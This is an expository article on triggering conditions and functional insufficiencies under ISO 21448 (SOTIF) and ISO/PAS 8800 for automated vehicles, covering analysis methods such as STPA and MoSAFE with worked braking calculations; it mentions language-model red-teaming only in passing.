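# Triggering conditions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and how far red-teaming language models resembles the search for them

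## What the standards cover and what a triggering condition is

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), is an international standard that addresses the harm vehicles can cause even when nothing in them has broken. It applies to functions that use sensors and complex algorithms to interpret the road, from automatic emergency braking to fully automated driving. Such a function can work as built and still behave dangerously when a condition on the road exposes a weakness in the design. Engineers call that condition a triggering condition, and they call the field SOTIF. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends the approach to learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

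### The road sign

ISO (2022) illustrates the idea with a car on a highway that brakes because its automated emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. No sensor has failed, and the software runs as written.

ISO uses the term "performance insufficiency" for a weakness in the car, such as perception that is not accurate enough or an algorithm that puts some signs in the wrong class. It describes the triggering condition, which is on the road, as "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification". That is not quite the same thing as the sign. The car had the same insufficiency on every earlier trip, but it presumably passed a great many signs without braking. Something about this one made the difference, perhaps its position on a bend or low sun on its surface, and until somebody works out what it was, nobody can tell how often the misidentification will happen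 again.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives a case where the condition is easier to name. A car with lane centring and adaptive cruise control has a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. This usually does not matter, but when a slower vehicle is ahead in the lane on a bend, the radar detects it late, and the car brakes too late and hits it. The triggering condition is the combination of the bend and the slower vehicle, since either alone would have been harmless.

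ISO defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that link them. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole vehicle that can become a source of harm. Several conditions that build up gradually can together count as the trigger. ISO calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition until someone has established that it has this effect, and much of what an analysis finds remains potential for some time.

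Some writers define a triggering condition more narrowly. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes a definition that requires the condition to be external to the vehicle. ISO's own definition has no such limit. A scene can include the car's tyre pressure or what its user is doing, and a driver's mistake can be a trigger too.

The performance insufficiency is one of two kinds of functional insufficiency. The other is an insufficiency of specification, where the requirement itself is wrong or incomplete, for example because it omits an uncommon road sign. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario that exposes both, in which an automated car follows a truck carrying plates of ice. The car can observe the truck's load only to a limited extent, so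 it fails to adjust its distance, which is a performance insufficiency. If a plate then falls, the evasive manoeuvre in the car's specification is inadequate, which is an insufficiency of specification. Better sensors would not fix this second problem, because the car would detect the ice and still carry out the inadequate manoeuvre.

### From condition to harm

ISO describes a chain of cause and effect between the triggering condition and the injury. The table follows this chain through two cases. For the road sign, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the later links, from unintended braking to a rear-end collision. For the second case, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes an object detector that misses an obstacle.

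| Link in the chain | A sign read as a vehicle | A stopped vehicle missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggering condition | The circumstance that leads to the misreading | The stopped vehicle, together with bad weather or its own unusual appearance |
| Functional insufficiency | Low accuracy of perception | Too low a detection rate |
| Output insufficiency | The detector reports a vehicle that is not there | The detector reports nothing |
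| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes without cause | The car does not brake |
| Hazardous event | The car brakes with another vehicle close behind | The car fails to brake as it nears the stopped vehicle |
| Harm | Injury in a rear-end collision | Injury in a collision with the stopped vehicle |

An output insufficiency belongs to one element, such as the detector, whereas hazardous behaviour belongs to the vehicle. Some chains have no output insufficiency because the weakness is already at vehicle level. Czarnecki and Kuwajima mention a specification that sets an inadequate level of braking for some scenario. The car will then brake wrongly even if every element produces a correct output.

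ISO places the hazard, the *potential* source of harm, between hazardous behaviour and the hazardous event. The hazard becomes a hazardous event only in a scenario where harm is possible. A car that brakes for a sign on an empty road has behaved hazardously, but no one is behind it to be harmed. Even a hazardous event can end without harm if someone gains control of it in time, for example if the driver behind brakes or the vehicle ahead pulls away.

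A wrong output also often causes no harm. If the detector loses the stopped vehicle for one frame, the car brakes a moment late and compensates by braking harder, but if the detector misses the vehicle throughout the approach, the car cannot compensate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore argue that engineers should specify hazardous errors as patterns over time, and that ISO's chain lacks the concepts to do so. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who tests a detector on single images, because they cannot tell from a count of wrong detections how many could have hurt someone.

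The conditions that trigger an error can differ from those that turn it into harm. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, the colour of an obstacle can affect how a camera perceives it, but not whether a car that does not brake will hit it. Road friction affects the collision but not the camera's perception, and the presence of the obstacle affects both. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) adds that under ISO 21448 a developer who argues from how rarely a dangerous scenario occurs must allow for statistical dependence between the scenario and the trigger. Heavy rain, for instance, can both blind a camera and lengthen the stopping distance, so multiplying the two small probabilities as if they were independent gives too small a result.

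Putze and colleagues note that ISO defines hazards, triggering conditions and both kinds of insufficiency in terms of "hazardous behaviour", but never defines hazardous behaviour itself. The diagrams in the standard suggest a meaning, but only by referring back to the terms that depend on it. "Hazardous event" is also ambiguous, because one reading confines it to a point in time and another, from an older standard, does not. They propose defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, which removes the circularity. These problems probably matter little to someone looking for triggering conditions, since nobody disputes that braking for a road sign is hazardous, but they matter more to someone who has to count hazardous events per hour and compare the count with a limit.

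#### One weak element or several

ISO also distinguishes between single-point and multiple-point functional insufficiencies. A single-point insufficiency of an element leads directly to hazardous behaviour once a triggering condition activates it, while a multiple-point insufficiency does so only together with insufficiencies of other elements.

The same weakness can be a single-point or a multiple-point insufficiency, depending on the architecture. If the car brakes on the camera's output alone, a classifier that confuses signs with vehicles is a single-point insufficiency. If the car brakes only when the radar confirms an object in its path, the same classifier causes false braking only when the radar also errs, for instance by placing the metal sign in the car's lane. The search for triggers is then a search for circumstances that mislead the camera and radar at the same time, which may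 be quite different from those that most often mislead the camera.

### Misuse

People also use vehicles in ways the manufacturer did not intend, often because they trust the system too much. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse of this kind and classifies it by where it occurs in the chain of events leading to harm.

ISO counts direct misuse as a potential triggering condition because it can help cause the hazardous behaviour. For example, a driver switches on a highway function in a town, and the car does not react to a stop sign. This counts as direct misuse whether or not the car has a localisation component to prevent activation in the wrong place.

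Indirect misuse makes the hazardous behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse, but cannot cause it, so ISO does not count it as a potential triggering condition. The standard example is a driver who falls asleep while using a Level 2 highway assistant, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Another example is a passenger who takes off the seat belt in a self-driving car.

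A triggering condition can still be involved in indirect misuse, because modern cars monitor their drivers and that monitoring has its own weaknesses. Under the second half of ISO's definition, the reaction that a triggering condition sets off may contribute to an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, indirect misuse. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 car with a camera that watches for driver inattention. Harm occurs only if, in the same scenario, the driver is inattentive, one triggering condition defeats the camera, and another sends the car on a wrong trajectory. An analysis of only the road-facing sensors would miss the condition that defeats the camera.

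### Known and unknown, hazardous and not hazardous

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios relevant to a function into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, meaning that they cause hazardous behaviour. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 the known hazardous ones, area 3 the unknown hazardous ones and area 4 the unknown ones that are not hazardous. The 2019 forerunner of the standard used "safe" and "unsafe" for the same division. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) singles out area 3 as the novel part of the scheme, because it explicitly includes unknown dangers in the work.

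Testing moves scenarios from unknown to known. If a test drive turns up a sign that makes the car brake, the scenario passes from area 3 to area 2. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, describes this as an unknown hazardous scenario turning into a known hazardous one. Testing also uncovers scenarios in which the car does well, and these pass from area 4 to area 1. A change to the function, such as a better classifier or a second sensor that has to agree, can then move a hazardous scenario from area 2 to area 1. Until that change is made, the discovery does not make the cars on the road any safer.

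Area 2 may still contain scenarios when the vehicle goes on sale. Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise the standard as requiring the developer to reduce the probability that known scenarios cause hazardous behaviour to an acceptable level through functional modification, and to do the same for area 3 through verification and validation. They also repeat ISO's warning that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk. For example, a hundred scenarios that each occur once in the life of a fleet may matter less than one that occurs every winter morning.

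In ISO 21448, "known" means known to the developer. Drivers in cold countries are familiar with ice on truck roofs, but if nobody on the development team has thought of it or recorded it, the scenario is unknown in ISO's sense. Two manufacturers can therefore sell cars for the same roads and have quite different sets of unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3). Whether a scenario is hazardous also depends on the design, since a bend that causes problems for a radar with a narrow field of view may cause none for a radar with a wide one.

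A team can therefore reduce its unknown area just by listing more scenarios, without any driving. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), a methodological document from the French transport ministry, states that the main purpose of generating scenarios is to reduce the space of unknown ones, and that assessing how critical they are is a separate task. So a long list of scenarios is weak evidence of safety unless someone has also run them and fixed what went wrong.

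It also follows that nobody can measure area 3 directly. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a systematic review, notes that ISO 21448 supplies no metric for how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are, and instead suggests 16 methods of evaluating residual risk. According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, ISO 21448 allows for gaps in the requirements and for repeated experiments to find them, but assumes that developers can make the specification complete enough before deployment. That assumption is at least plausible for a braking assistant on a highway, but it is much less clear that it holds for a driverless car in a city. Koopman and Widen list robotaxis that dragged away emergency-scene tape and drove into wet concrete.

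### Which standard covers what

ISO 26262, the older standard for road vehicles, covers functional safety. It addresses faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. According to ISO, it is based on the assumption that the intended functionality is safe, and it addresses departures from that functionality. A second standard was necessary because a vehicle can misread a road sign without any such fault.

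ISO separates functional insufficiencies from the systematic faults covered by ISO 26262 because the remedies differ, though it concedes that the insufficiencies could also be read as systematic faults. On that reading, a classifier that confuses signs with vehicles has a bug. The separation is also partly supported by ISO's definition of intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal given the inherent limits of the components and the technology. No classifier is right every time, so some misreadings, though unwelcome, are part of the function as its developer intended it.

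| Cause of the danger | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- |
| Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities of the vehicle | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Direct effects of a technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor | Standards for that technology |
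| Errors of AI elements, whether from faults or insufficiencies | ISO/PAS 8800, on top of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers a kind of component, whereas ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 each cover a kind of cause. It tailors or extends both standards for AI elements and adds its own causal model for errors in those elements, but leaves the analysis of vehicle hazards to the other standards. ISO 21448 applies only where awareness of the situation is essential to safety, so an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

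ISO 21448 excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers and the direct effects of a technology. It also excludes hazards such as electric shock or fire, unless the intended functionality directly causes them. Other exclusions are "cybersecurity threats" and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. The standard is also not meant for existing functions, such as airbags, that have well-established and well-trusted test methods.

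The draft of the standard (ISO, 2021) gave an example of feature abuse in which a driver puts a substitute hand on the steering wheel to fool the system that checks for hands. A driver who dozes off, by contrast, is within scope. The two cases differ in intent, though the outcome on the road may be identical. Intent also matters when a classifier misreads a sign. Dirt that causes the misreading is a triggering condition, while a person who alters the sign to cause it looks more like an attacker, even though the weakness in the classifier is the same. This boundary complicates any comparison with red-teaming, the deliberate probing of an AI system to elicit harmful or incorrect behaviour, because the person typing is often playing an adversary.

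### History and order of work

Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016. The first published version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a Publicly Available Specification, which has less standing than a full standard. It was intended especially for emergency braking and for driver assistance of levels 1 and 2. The full standard, published in June 2022, extended the scope to every level of driving automation, reworked the definitions and added a clause on the time after release. According to Putze and colleagues, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in the standard. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on 13 December 2024.

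Both documents are now under revision. ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* lists a second edition of ISO 21448 that will replace the 2022 text. The new edition is an approved project at an early stage, and its scope and exclusions so far match those of 2022. *Road vehicles*, from the German standards body DIN, gives the project's starting date as 14 October 2025. In February 2026, ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. On 7 October 2026, it registered two projects for full International Standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements.

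The working part of the 2022 standard consists of nine clauses:

5. Specification and design of the function, including its operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions for its use.
6. Identification and evaluation of hazards, and acceptance criteria, which state how much risk is not unreasonable.
7. Identification and evaluation of potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions.
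8. Functional modifications to reduce the risk.
9. Strategy for verification and validation.
10. Evaluation of known scenarios.
11. Evaluation of unknown scenarios.
12. Evaluation of whether the function has achieved SOTIF, with a recommendation on release.
13. Activities during operation, such as field monitoring.

Developers can stop early or repeat some of these clauses. Betschinske and colleagues explain that, under Clause 6, a hazardous behaviour needs no further analysis if each of its hazards is either controllable in general or harmless. Unintended braking does not qualify, since drivers behind cannot always avoid a collision and the collision can injure people. Whenever the risk turns out to be too high, developers modify the function under Clause 8 and return to Clause 5. The search for triggering conditions begins with a desk analysis in Clause 7, and Clauses 11 and 13 deal with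 those that the analysis missed.

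## Finding triggering conditions by analysing the design

In the desk analysis under Clause 7 of ISO 21448, engineers study the design of the function and the conditions in its ODD, list potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and record which condition could activate which insufficiency. They then assess whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that this means estimating how likely the hazard is, because the engineers have to compare the risk with the acceptance criteria from Clause 6.

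An engineer can work forwards from a known cause, such as low sun in front of a camera, to what the car will do, or backwards from a hazard, such as a car that comes too close to a pedestrian, to the conditions that could cause it. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, point out that ISO 21448 mainly outlines the forward direction. That direction hardly helps anyone find new triggering conditions, because it starts from ones that are already known.

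### Seven methods on one trajectory planner

ISO suggests a long list of methods for Clause 7 and leaves the choice to the developer. Conrad and Schildbach picked ten as relevant to a trajectory planner, the part of an automated car that decides where the car should be over the next few seconds. They applied six of the ten, plus one from a separate ISO list for planning algorithms.

Conrad and Schildbach's planner uses model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds it predicts the car's motion over the next six seconds with a mathematical model and solves an optimisation problem to find the best steering and drive commands. The solution has to avoid collisions, keep the car in its lane and respect the speed limit. The planner then passes the planned path to a tracking controller and starts again. Conrad and Schildbach specified it for German motorways and for three functions, from Level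 2 lane centring to a Level 4 highway pilot. They worked like a supplier who doesn't know which car a component will go into, so they wrote down assumptions about everything around the planner. For example, they assumed that the map is accurate and the list of surrounding objects is complete. They considered two hazards, the car leaving its lane and the car hitting something.

| Method | What the engineers look for | An example from the planner |
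| --- | --- | --- |
| ODD, use cases and scenarios | Situations that the requirements leave out | In a traffic jam, the planner cannot help to form the corridor that German drivers open for ambulances |
| System architecture | Trouble between parts that each work alone | The planner and the tracking controller both correct the car's course, so a gust on a bridge could start an oscillation |
| Functional dependencies | Effects of the limits of neighbouring modules | An object that falls from a truck appears too late for the planner to find a new path in time |
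| Algorithms and their outputs | Assumptions in the mathematics | The motion model neglects body roll, which a lopsided load can make large |
| Boundary values | Extreme values in combination | The strongest permitted side wind on the most steeply banked road |
| Common triggering conditions | Conditions that upset similar systems | Dirty or suddenly vanishing lane markings |
| Environment and location | Unusual places and road users | A wrong-way driver, or the end of the motorway |

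Scenario analysis is useful early, when little more than a specification exists, and it is good at finding insufficiencies of specification. Testing this planner against its requirements will not reveal the missing ambulance corridor, because the requirements do not include one. Reading the requirements can also expose a gap, as in ISO's example of an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete headway specification lets the car follow too closely. Conrad and Schildbach did not pursue this method or the analyses of field experience, interfaces and actuators.

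Analysing the algorithm is useful when the team can read its mathematics, as it can here. One finding came from the scenario analysis but needs only simple arithmetic. Some stretches of the Autobahn have no speed limit, and the planner looks six seconds ahead. If a stationary queue lies just beyond that horizon and the car cannot swerve, the car must be able to stop within six seconds, so its speed must not exceed its deceleration multiplied by six seconds. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², the limit is about 130 km/h. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.15, the lowest value in the original ODD, it is about 32 km/h. Conrad and Schildbach added the formula to the ODD as a speed limit.

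Boundary-value analysis suits quantities with known limits, such as wind speed, bank angle or tyre stiffness. Its weakness is the number of possible combinations. Conrad and Schildbach combine only two extreme values at a time and keep the other parameters at normal values, so they can miss a danger that arises only when three values are extreme. Lists of common triggers and field experience are most useful for a type of product that has been on the road for years. Conrad and Schildbach knew of no such list for trajectory planners, so they borrowed conditions from a study of lane-keeping assistance. For many of these conditions, they could not tell whether the problems would arise in the planner or in some other part of the car.

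The analysis produced 40 numbered triggering conditions, several with variants, and 14 functional insufficiencies. The two lists do not correspond one to one. A wrong-way driver can leave the planner with no collision-free path or lead it into a dangerous manoeuvre, and a dozen other conditions can have the same effects. One insufficiency, the solver failing for numerical reasons although a safe path exists, has no known trigger.

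The redesign adds a second planner that runs in the background with a better tyre model and without the comfort constraints, plus a module that decides when to switch to it. The planner also gets special driving modes, for instance for the ambulance corridor. Other remedies shrink the ODD by raising the lowest permitted temperature from −20 °C to +4 °C and requiring the road to have a game fence to keep out wild boar. Others make another part of the car responsible for recognising the wrong-way driver and handing over to a separate emergency planner. That is reasonable for a supplier, but somebody still has to look for the triggering conditions that part will have.

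Conrad and Schildbach did all of this analysis on paper. They describe simulations that would confirm the boundary-value findings but leave running them to future work, so most of the 40 conditions are still "potential" in ISO's sense.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), introduced by Nancy Leveson, treats a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. The analyst asks which commands would be unsafe and why a controller might issue them. STPA is attractive for SOTIF because the analysis covers causes other than broken parts. An annex of ISO 21448 includes an example of STPA.

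In an early application from the US government, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) studied a generic Level 3 highway chauffeur, a system that drives by itself on highways while a person stands ready to take over. They followed the 2019 forerunner of the standard, which used the term "triggering events". They described the system down to its sensor types and main algorithms, identified the vehicle-level hazards, and then reviewed the known limitations of each component. They also used STPA to find further causes, including human ones.

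Becker and colleagues identified four hazards: the car leaves its lane or the road, changes into an occupied space, stops halfway through a lane change, or interferes with a more important safety system. They listed 59 potential triggering events from technical limitations, 22 from foreseeable misuse, and 126 example countermeasures. They also drew ideas from the coding scheme of the US database of fatal crashes, which was particularly useful for considering the odd behaviour of other people. For example, lane-centring systems often follow the vehicle ahead when they cannot find suitable lane markings. The crash codes include erratic driving, which led the team to ask what happens when that vehicle is swerving. One possible remedy is to compare its path with nearby landmarks.

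The study analysed a reference design of the chauffeur without simulation or testing, so its 81 events show what the process can produce, not how any particular car behaves.

Graubohm and colleagues applied STPA more strictly, to a Level 4 vehicle and a single hazard, the car coming closer to a pedestrian than an adequate minimum distance. Their procedure has five steps, the last of which they added themselves.

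1. List losses and hazards. Here the loss is human death or injury.
2. Model the control structure, meaning the controllers, actuators, sensors and the process they control, with the commands and feedback between them.
3. Derive unsafe control actions with guide words: a command is missing, wrong, too early or too late, or lasts too long or too short a time.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about and lead to harm.
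5. For each loss scenario, describe the triggering conditions and the functional insufficiency that connects them to it.

As a step between the hazard and the commands, they also listed what the car would have to do wrong, such as failing to brake to a standstill for a pedestrian in its lane or steering out of its lane towards a pedestrian nearby. This led to 14 unsafe control actions. They set aside two that concerned human error in remote operation and derived 103 loss scenarios from the other 12. In one of these, the motion controller issues no brake command because the car estimates its own movement badly. Only 55 of the 103 had a possible link to triggering conditions. Most of the rest described failures of control units or communication networks, which belong to functional safety under ISO 26262.

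They described 18 triggering conditions for the 55 scenarios. Some conditions were connected to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions. One of the conditions is low sun, which can dazzle the sensors. If the perception system is not robust enough against that, the car reacts too late to a person in its path.

The count of 18 conditions depends on how finely one divides the weather into categories. ISO's annex lists rain, sleet, snowfall, lying snow, hail and fog separately, among other things. Graubohm and colleagues used only rainfall, a wet road, a dirty road and a dirty vehicle, which was enough to try out the procedure. Another team could report 60 conditions from the same 55 scenarios without learning anything more about the car, so such totals are a poor basis for comparing analyses.

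The method also depends heavily on its inputs. Graubohm and colleagues stress that the analyst must supply the hazards at the start because STPA does not identify them, and they name the study by Becker and colleagues among publications that suggest it does. An omission at the next stage is just as damaging. If nobody thinks of the car steering towards a pedestrian, the analysis will miss the unsafe commands behind that behaviour and their triggers, however carefully the team completes the remaining steps.

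Zhu and colleagues, who proposed a two-dimensional matrix of heuristics for finding triggering conditions, objected that STPA gives too little guidance and ends in haphazard brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues agree about the guidance but not about the brainstorming, because the analyst always looks for causes of a specific danger at a specific place in the control structure. Their reply seems right for the steps up to the loss scenarios but is less convincing for the last step. There, the analyst can tell from the control structure that perception delivered false information, but still needs experience to know that low sun can cause this.

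### From interrupted braking to missed detections

The methods so far treat an error as a single event. A car can usually make up for one missed detection, but not for a long run of them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) therefore extends ISO's chain of cause and effect with errors that unfold over time. Their Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE) is a procedure for working out which sequences of errors are dangerous.

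STEAM sorts scenario conditions by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect the harm. For the camera-based car that fails to brake, the earlier examples of the obstacle, its colour and the road friction fall into place like this:

| | Affects whether harm follows | Does not affect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affects the input | Presence of an obstacle | Colour of the obstacle |
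| Does not affect the input | Road friction | Everything else, which the analyst can ignore |

The sorting saves work because an analyst judging how severe a failure to brake would be, under Clause 6, needs only the left-hand column and can use a simple model of moving vehicles. The analyst considers appearance, fog and scenery under Clause 7, when asking why the car failed to brake. In this scheme, triggering conditions are only a subset of the conditions that affect the input.

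That last rule fits some cases badly. Becker and colleagues list a triggering event in which the camera cannot detect black ice. The ice is dangerous because it leaves no trace in the image, so on a strict reading of STEAM it is not a trigger for a car that relies on cameras. One could instead call it an insufficiency of specification, because the specification did not require the car to allow for ice it cannot detect.

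#### How long a gap in braking is dangerous

MoSAFE starts at the vehicle and works backwards. In the worked example a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. It should brake gently at 1 m/s², which takes 112.5 metres and leaves it 5 metres short of the vehicle. At each moment the car calculates the deceleration it needs,

a = v² / (2(d − 5)),

where v is its speed in m/s and d its distance from the stopped vehicle in metres. It brakes at that rate, up to a maximum of 8 m/s². With no interruption, a stays at 1 throughout.

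Czarnecki and Kuwajima then interrupt the braking. They assume pessimistically that the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during the gap, as it would if it detected a clear road. Afterwards it has to brake harder, and it hits the vehicle if full braking is not enough. In one run they inserted two gaps of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. After the first, the car had to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1. After the second, it braked at full force and still hit the vehicle at 6 m/s.

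A single gap of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, stated without proof, that one gap can always replace several and cause a faster impact. The analyst therefore needs to find only the shortest single gap for each impact speed, and can ignore how a given total might be spread over the approach.

The shortest gap that leads to any contact follows from the braking distances. Suppose that a gap of τ seconds begins when the car is travelling at speed v. The car covers vτ + τ²/2 metres during the gap and then needs (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop at full braking. When the gap began, it was v²/2 + 5 metres from the vehicle. It just touches the vehicle if

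vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16 = v²/2 + 5.

The smallest τ that satisfies this equation for any value of v is 1.97 seconds, at a speed of about 2.5 m/s. The worst moment for a gap is therefore late in the approach, when the car is moving slowly and is only about 8 metres from the vehicle. A gap of the same length near the start does no harm, because the car has room to make up for it.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima repeat the calculation for the severity classes of ISO 26262, from S0 (least severe) to S3 (most severe), using statistics on injuries to belted front-seat occupants.

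| Highest severity possible | Impact speed (m/s) | Total interruption (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 | 2.29 to 2.76 |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 | 2.76 to 3.57 |
| S3 | 10.3 to 15 | 3.57 to 7.83 |

The difference between a harmless approach and one that could end in the most severe class is only 1.6 seconds. A steady error in braking strength, by contrast, has little effect. If the car always brakes at 14% less than the required rate, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because it keeps recalculating. Even at half the required rate, the overshoot is under 2 metres, which is within the 5-metre margin.

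The approach lasts 150 steps of 0.1 seconds each, and an interruption that covers fewer than 19 of them cannot cause a collision. The set of all interruptions of 19 steps or more is a *hazardous behaviour pattern*. This set is deliberately too wide and includes many sequences that would end safely.

#### Back through the planner and the tracker

The analyst next asks which errors inside the car could produce that pattern. Two conventional programs run between the detector and the brakes. The tracker keeps a record of objects over time, and the driving policy decides how hard to brake. The analyst works out each program's *weakest precondition*, the full set of input errors that would produce the dangerous output.

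The dangerous input pattern is easy to find for the driving policy. If the tracker reports no object at some step, the policy stops braking at that step and resumes when the tracker reports the object again. The input pattern is therefore the same as the output pattern, at least 19 missing steps out of 150.

The tracker tolerates more errors, because it drops an object only after the detector has missed it several times in a row. Isolated misses have no effect. The exact set of dangerous sequences is hard to write down, but the tracker never adds misses of its own, so 19 missing steps at its output require at least 19 misses by the detector. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept this looser condition and define a *hazardous error pattern* for the detector as 19 or more missed detections within 150 frames. Fewer than 19 missed detections cannot cause a collision in this scenario, and fewer than 35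 cannot cause one of severity S3.

The probability of the braking failure can then be no higher than the probability of the error pattern. The limit set for the failure can therefore also serve as the limit for the error pattern, which gives the team that trains the detector a requirement it can test without a car. If the detector exceeds the limit, the developer can improve it, make the tracker tolerate longer gaps, or exclude from the ODD the conditions in which the detector does badly. Making the tracker more tolerant probably has a drawback, because it may also hold on to false objects for longer.

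Real cars have more than one source of error. If the car also underestimates its own speed, it will brake too gently. Czarnecki and Kuwajima combine missed detections and speed errors in a fault tree, a diagram of how errors lead to a failure. Because the two errors are independent in their system, the total risk is roughly the sum of the two risks when the probabilities are small. But a camera and a lidar may well miss the same vehicle in the same fog, and such cases need a pattern that covers both sensors.

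#### The check in a simulator

Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the result on WISE-ADS, a complete software stack for automated driving, in a detailed simulator. They first adjusted the model to the real system, including its reaction times. The adjusted model predicted that up to 7 missed frames would be safe if the detector had not yet found the vehicle, and up to 16 if it had, because the tracker bridges 9 missed frames. They then blocked between 23 and 27 consecutive detections at the most dangerous moment and ran each case 100 times.

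The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27. The model was therefore conservative, as intended, mainly because the simulated car accelerated less during the gap than the model assumed. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. Without the model to identify the worst moment, a search through random error sequences would probably have needed orders of magnitude more runs.

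Czarnecki and Kuwajima base their requirement on the simulator's threshold, so the detector must rarely miss 24 or more of the 56 frames in an undisturbed approach in this system. The analysis guarantees safety only for a threshold of 16. The evidence for going from 16 to 24 is experimental, and 100 runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3%. That rate is not negligible for a function that stops behind other vehicles every day, so the looser threshold needs more evidence.

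Even so, the pattern is a much better measure than the average miss rate. If a detector misses one frame in ten, independently each time, the chance of 24 or more misses in 56 frames is about two in ten billion. A detector that recognises nine vehicles out of ten in every frame and never recognises the tenth, perhaps because of an unusual paint scheme, has the same average miss rate but produces the hazardous pattern in one approach out of ten. A lasting triggering condition has this effect because it makes the misses occur together.

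### Where analysis runs out

The backward derivation stops at the detector. Czarnecki and Kuwajima can write down what the tracker does in one formula, but nobody can do this for a neural network that turns an image into a list of objects, and inspecting its code reveals little about its logic. They therefore treat the sensor and detector together as a source of random errors and use tests to estimate how often the hazardous pattern occurs under different conditions. If the car consists mainly of neural networks, the derivation cannot begin, because the networks pass each other internal representations that people cannot interpret, so there is no clear point at which to specify an error.

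From this, Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that it may be neither feasible nor necessary to identify triggering conditions, although ISO 21448 calls for it. A detector can miss an object because of the object's context, noise, or a general look of the scene that nobody can put into words. Proving the cause would require a second image that differs only in the suspected condition, which may be impossible to make. They propose instead to divide the driving conditions into classes, by type of vehicle, pose, road layout and weather, and to measure the rate of hazardous patterns in each class.

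This is persuasive about measurement, since a rate can be correct even if nobody knows its cause, but it holds only if the test data within each class resemble what the car will meet. If the trigger is a paint scheme that is common in one city and missing from the data, the measured rate for "truck, daylight, dry road" will be too low there, and the developer won't be able to tell from the figure. A developer who knows the triggering condition also knows what to fix. Czarnecki and Kuwajima concede that knowing the cause would strengthen the safety case, and they would use lists of common triggers to choose the classes.

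The other limits apply to conventional components as well. Analysis depends on a model of the system, so it misses whatever the model leaves out. Conrad and Schildbach assumed perfect perception, so a manufacturer can learn almost nothing from their 40 conditions about what could blind the cameras. Analysis also depends on what people can imagine. The last entry on their list, "potentially unknown traffic scenarios or traffic signs in other European countries", is a placeholder for conditions they could not name.

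Researchers acknowledge that the methods are immature. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that ISO 21448 suggests analysing the architecture but gives no concrete method. Conrad and Schildbach, writing in 2024, found little experience with the standard and few case studies. They cite Qidong and colleagues, who still consider the systematic analysis of insufficiencies and triggers a major challenge. Graubohm and colleagues consider their own procedure workable, but leave open how to check that an STPA was thorough, or how it would scale beyond one hazard.

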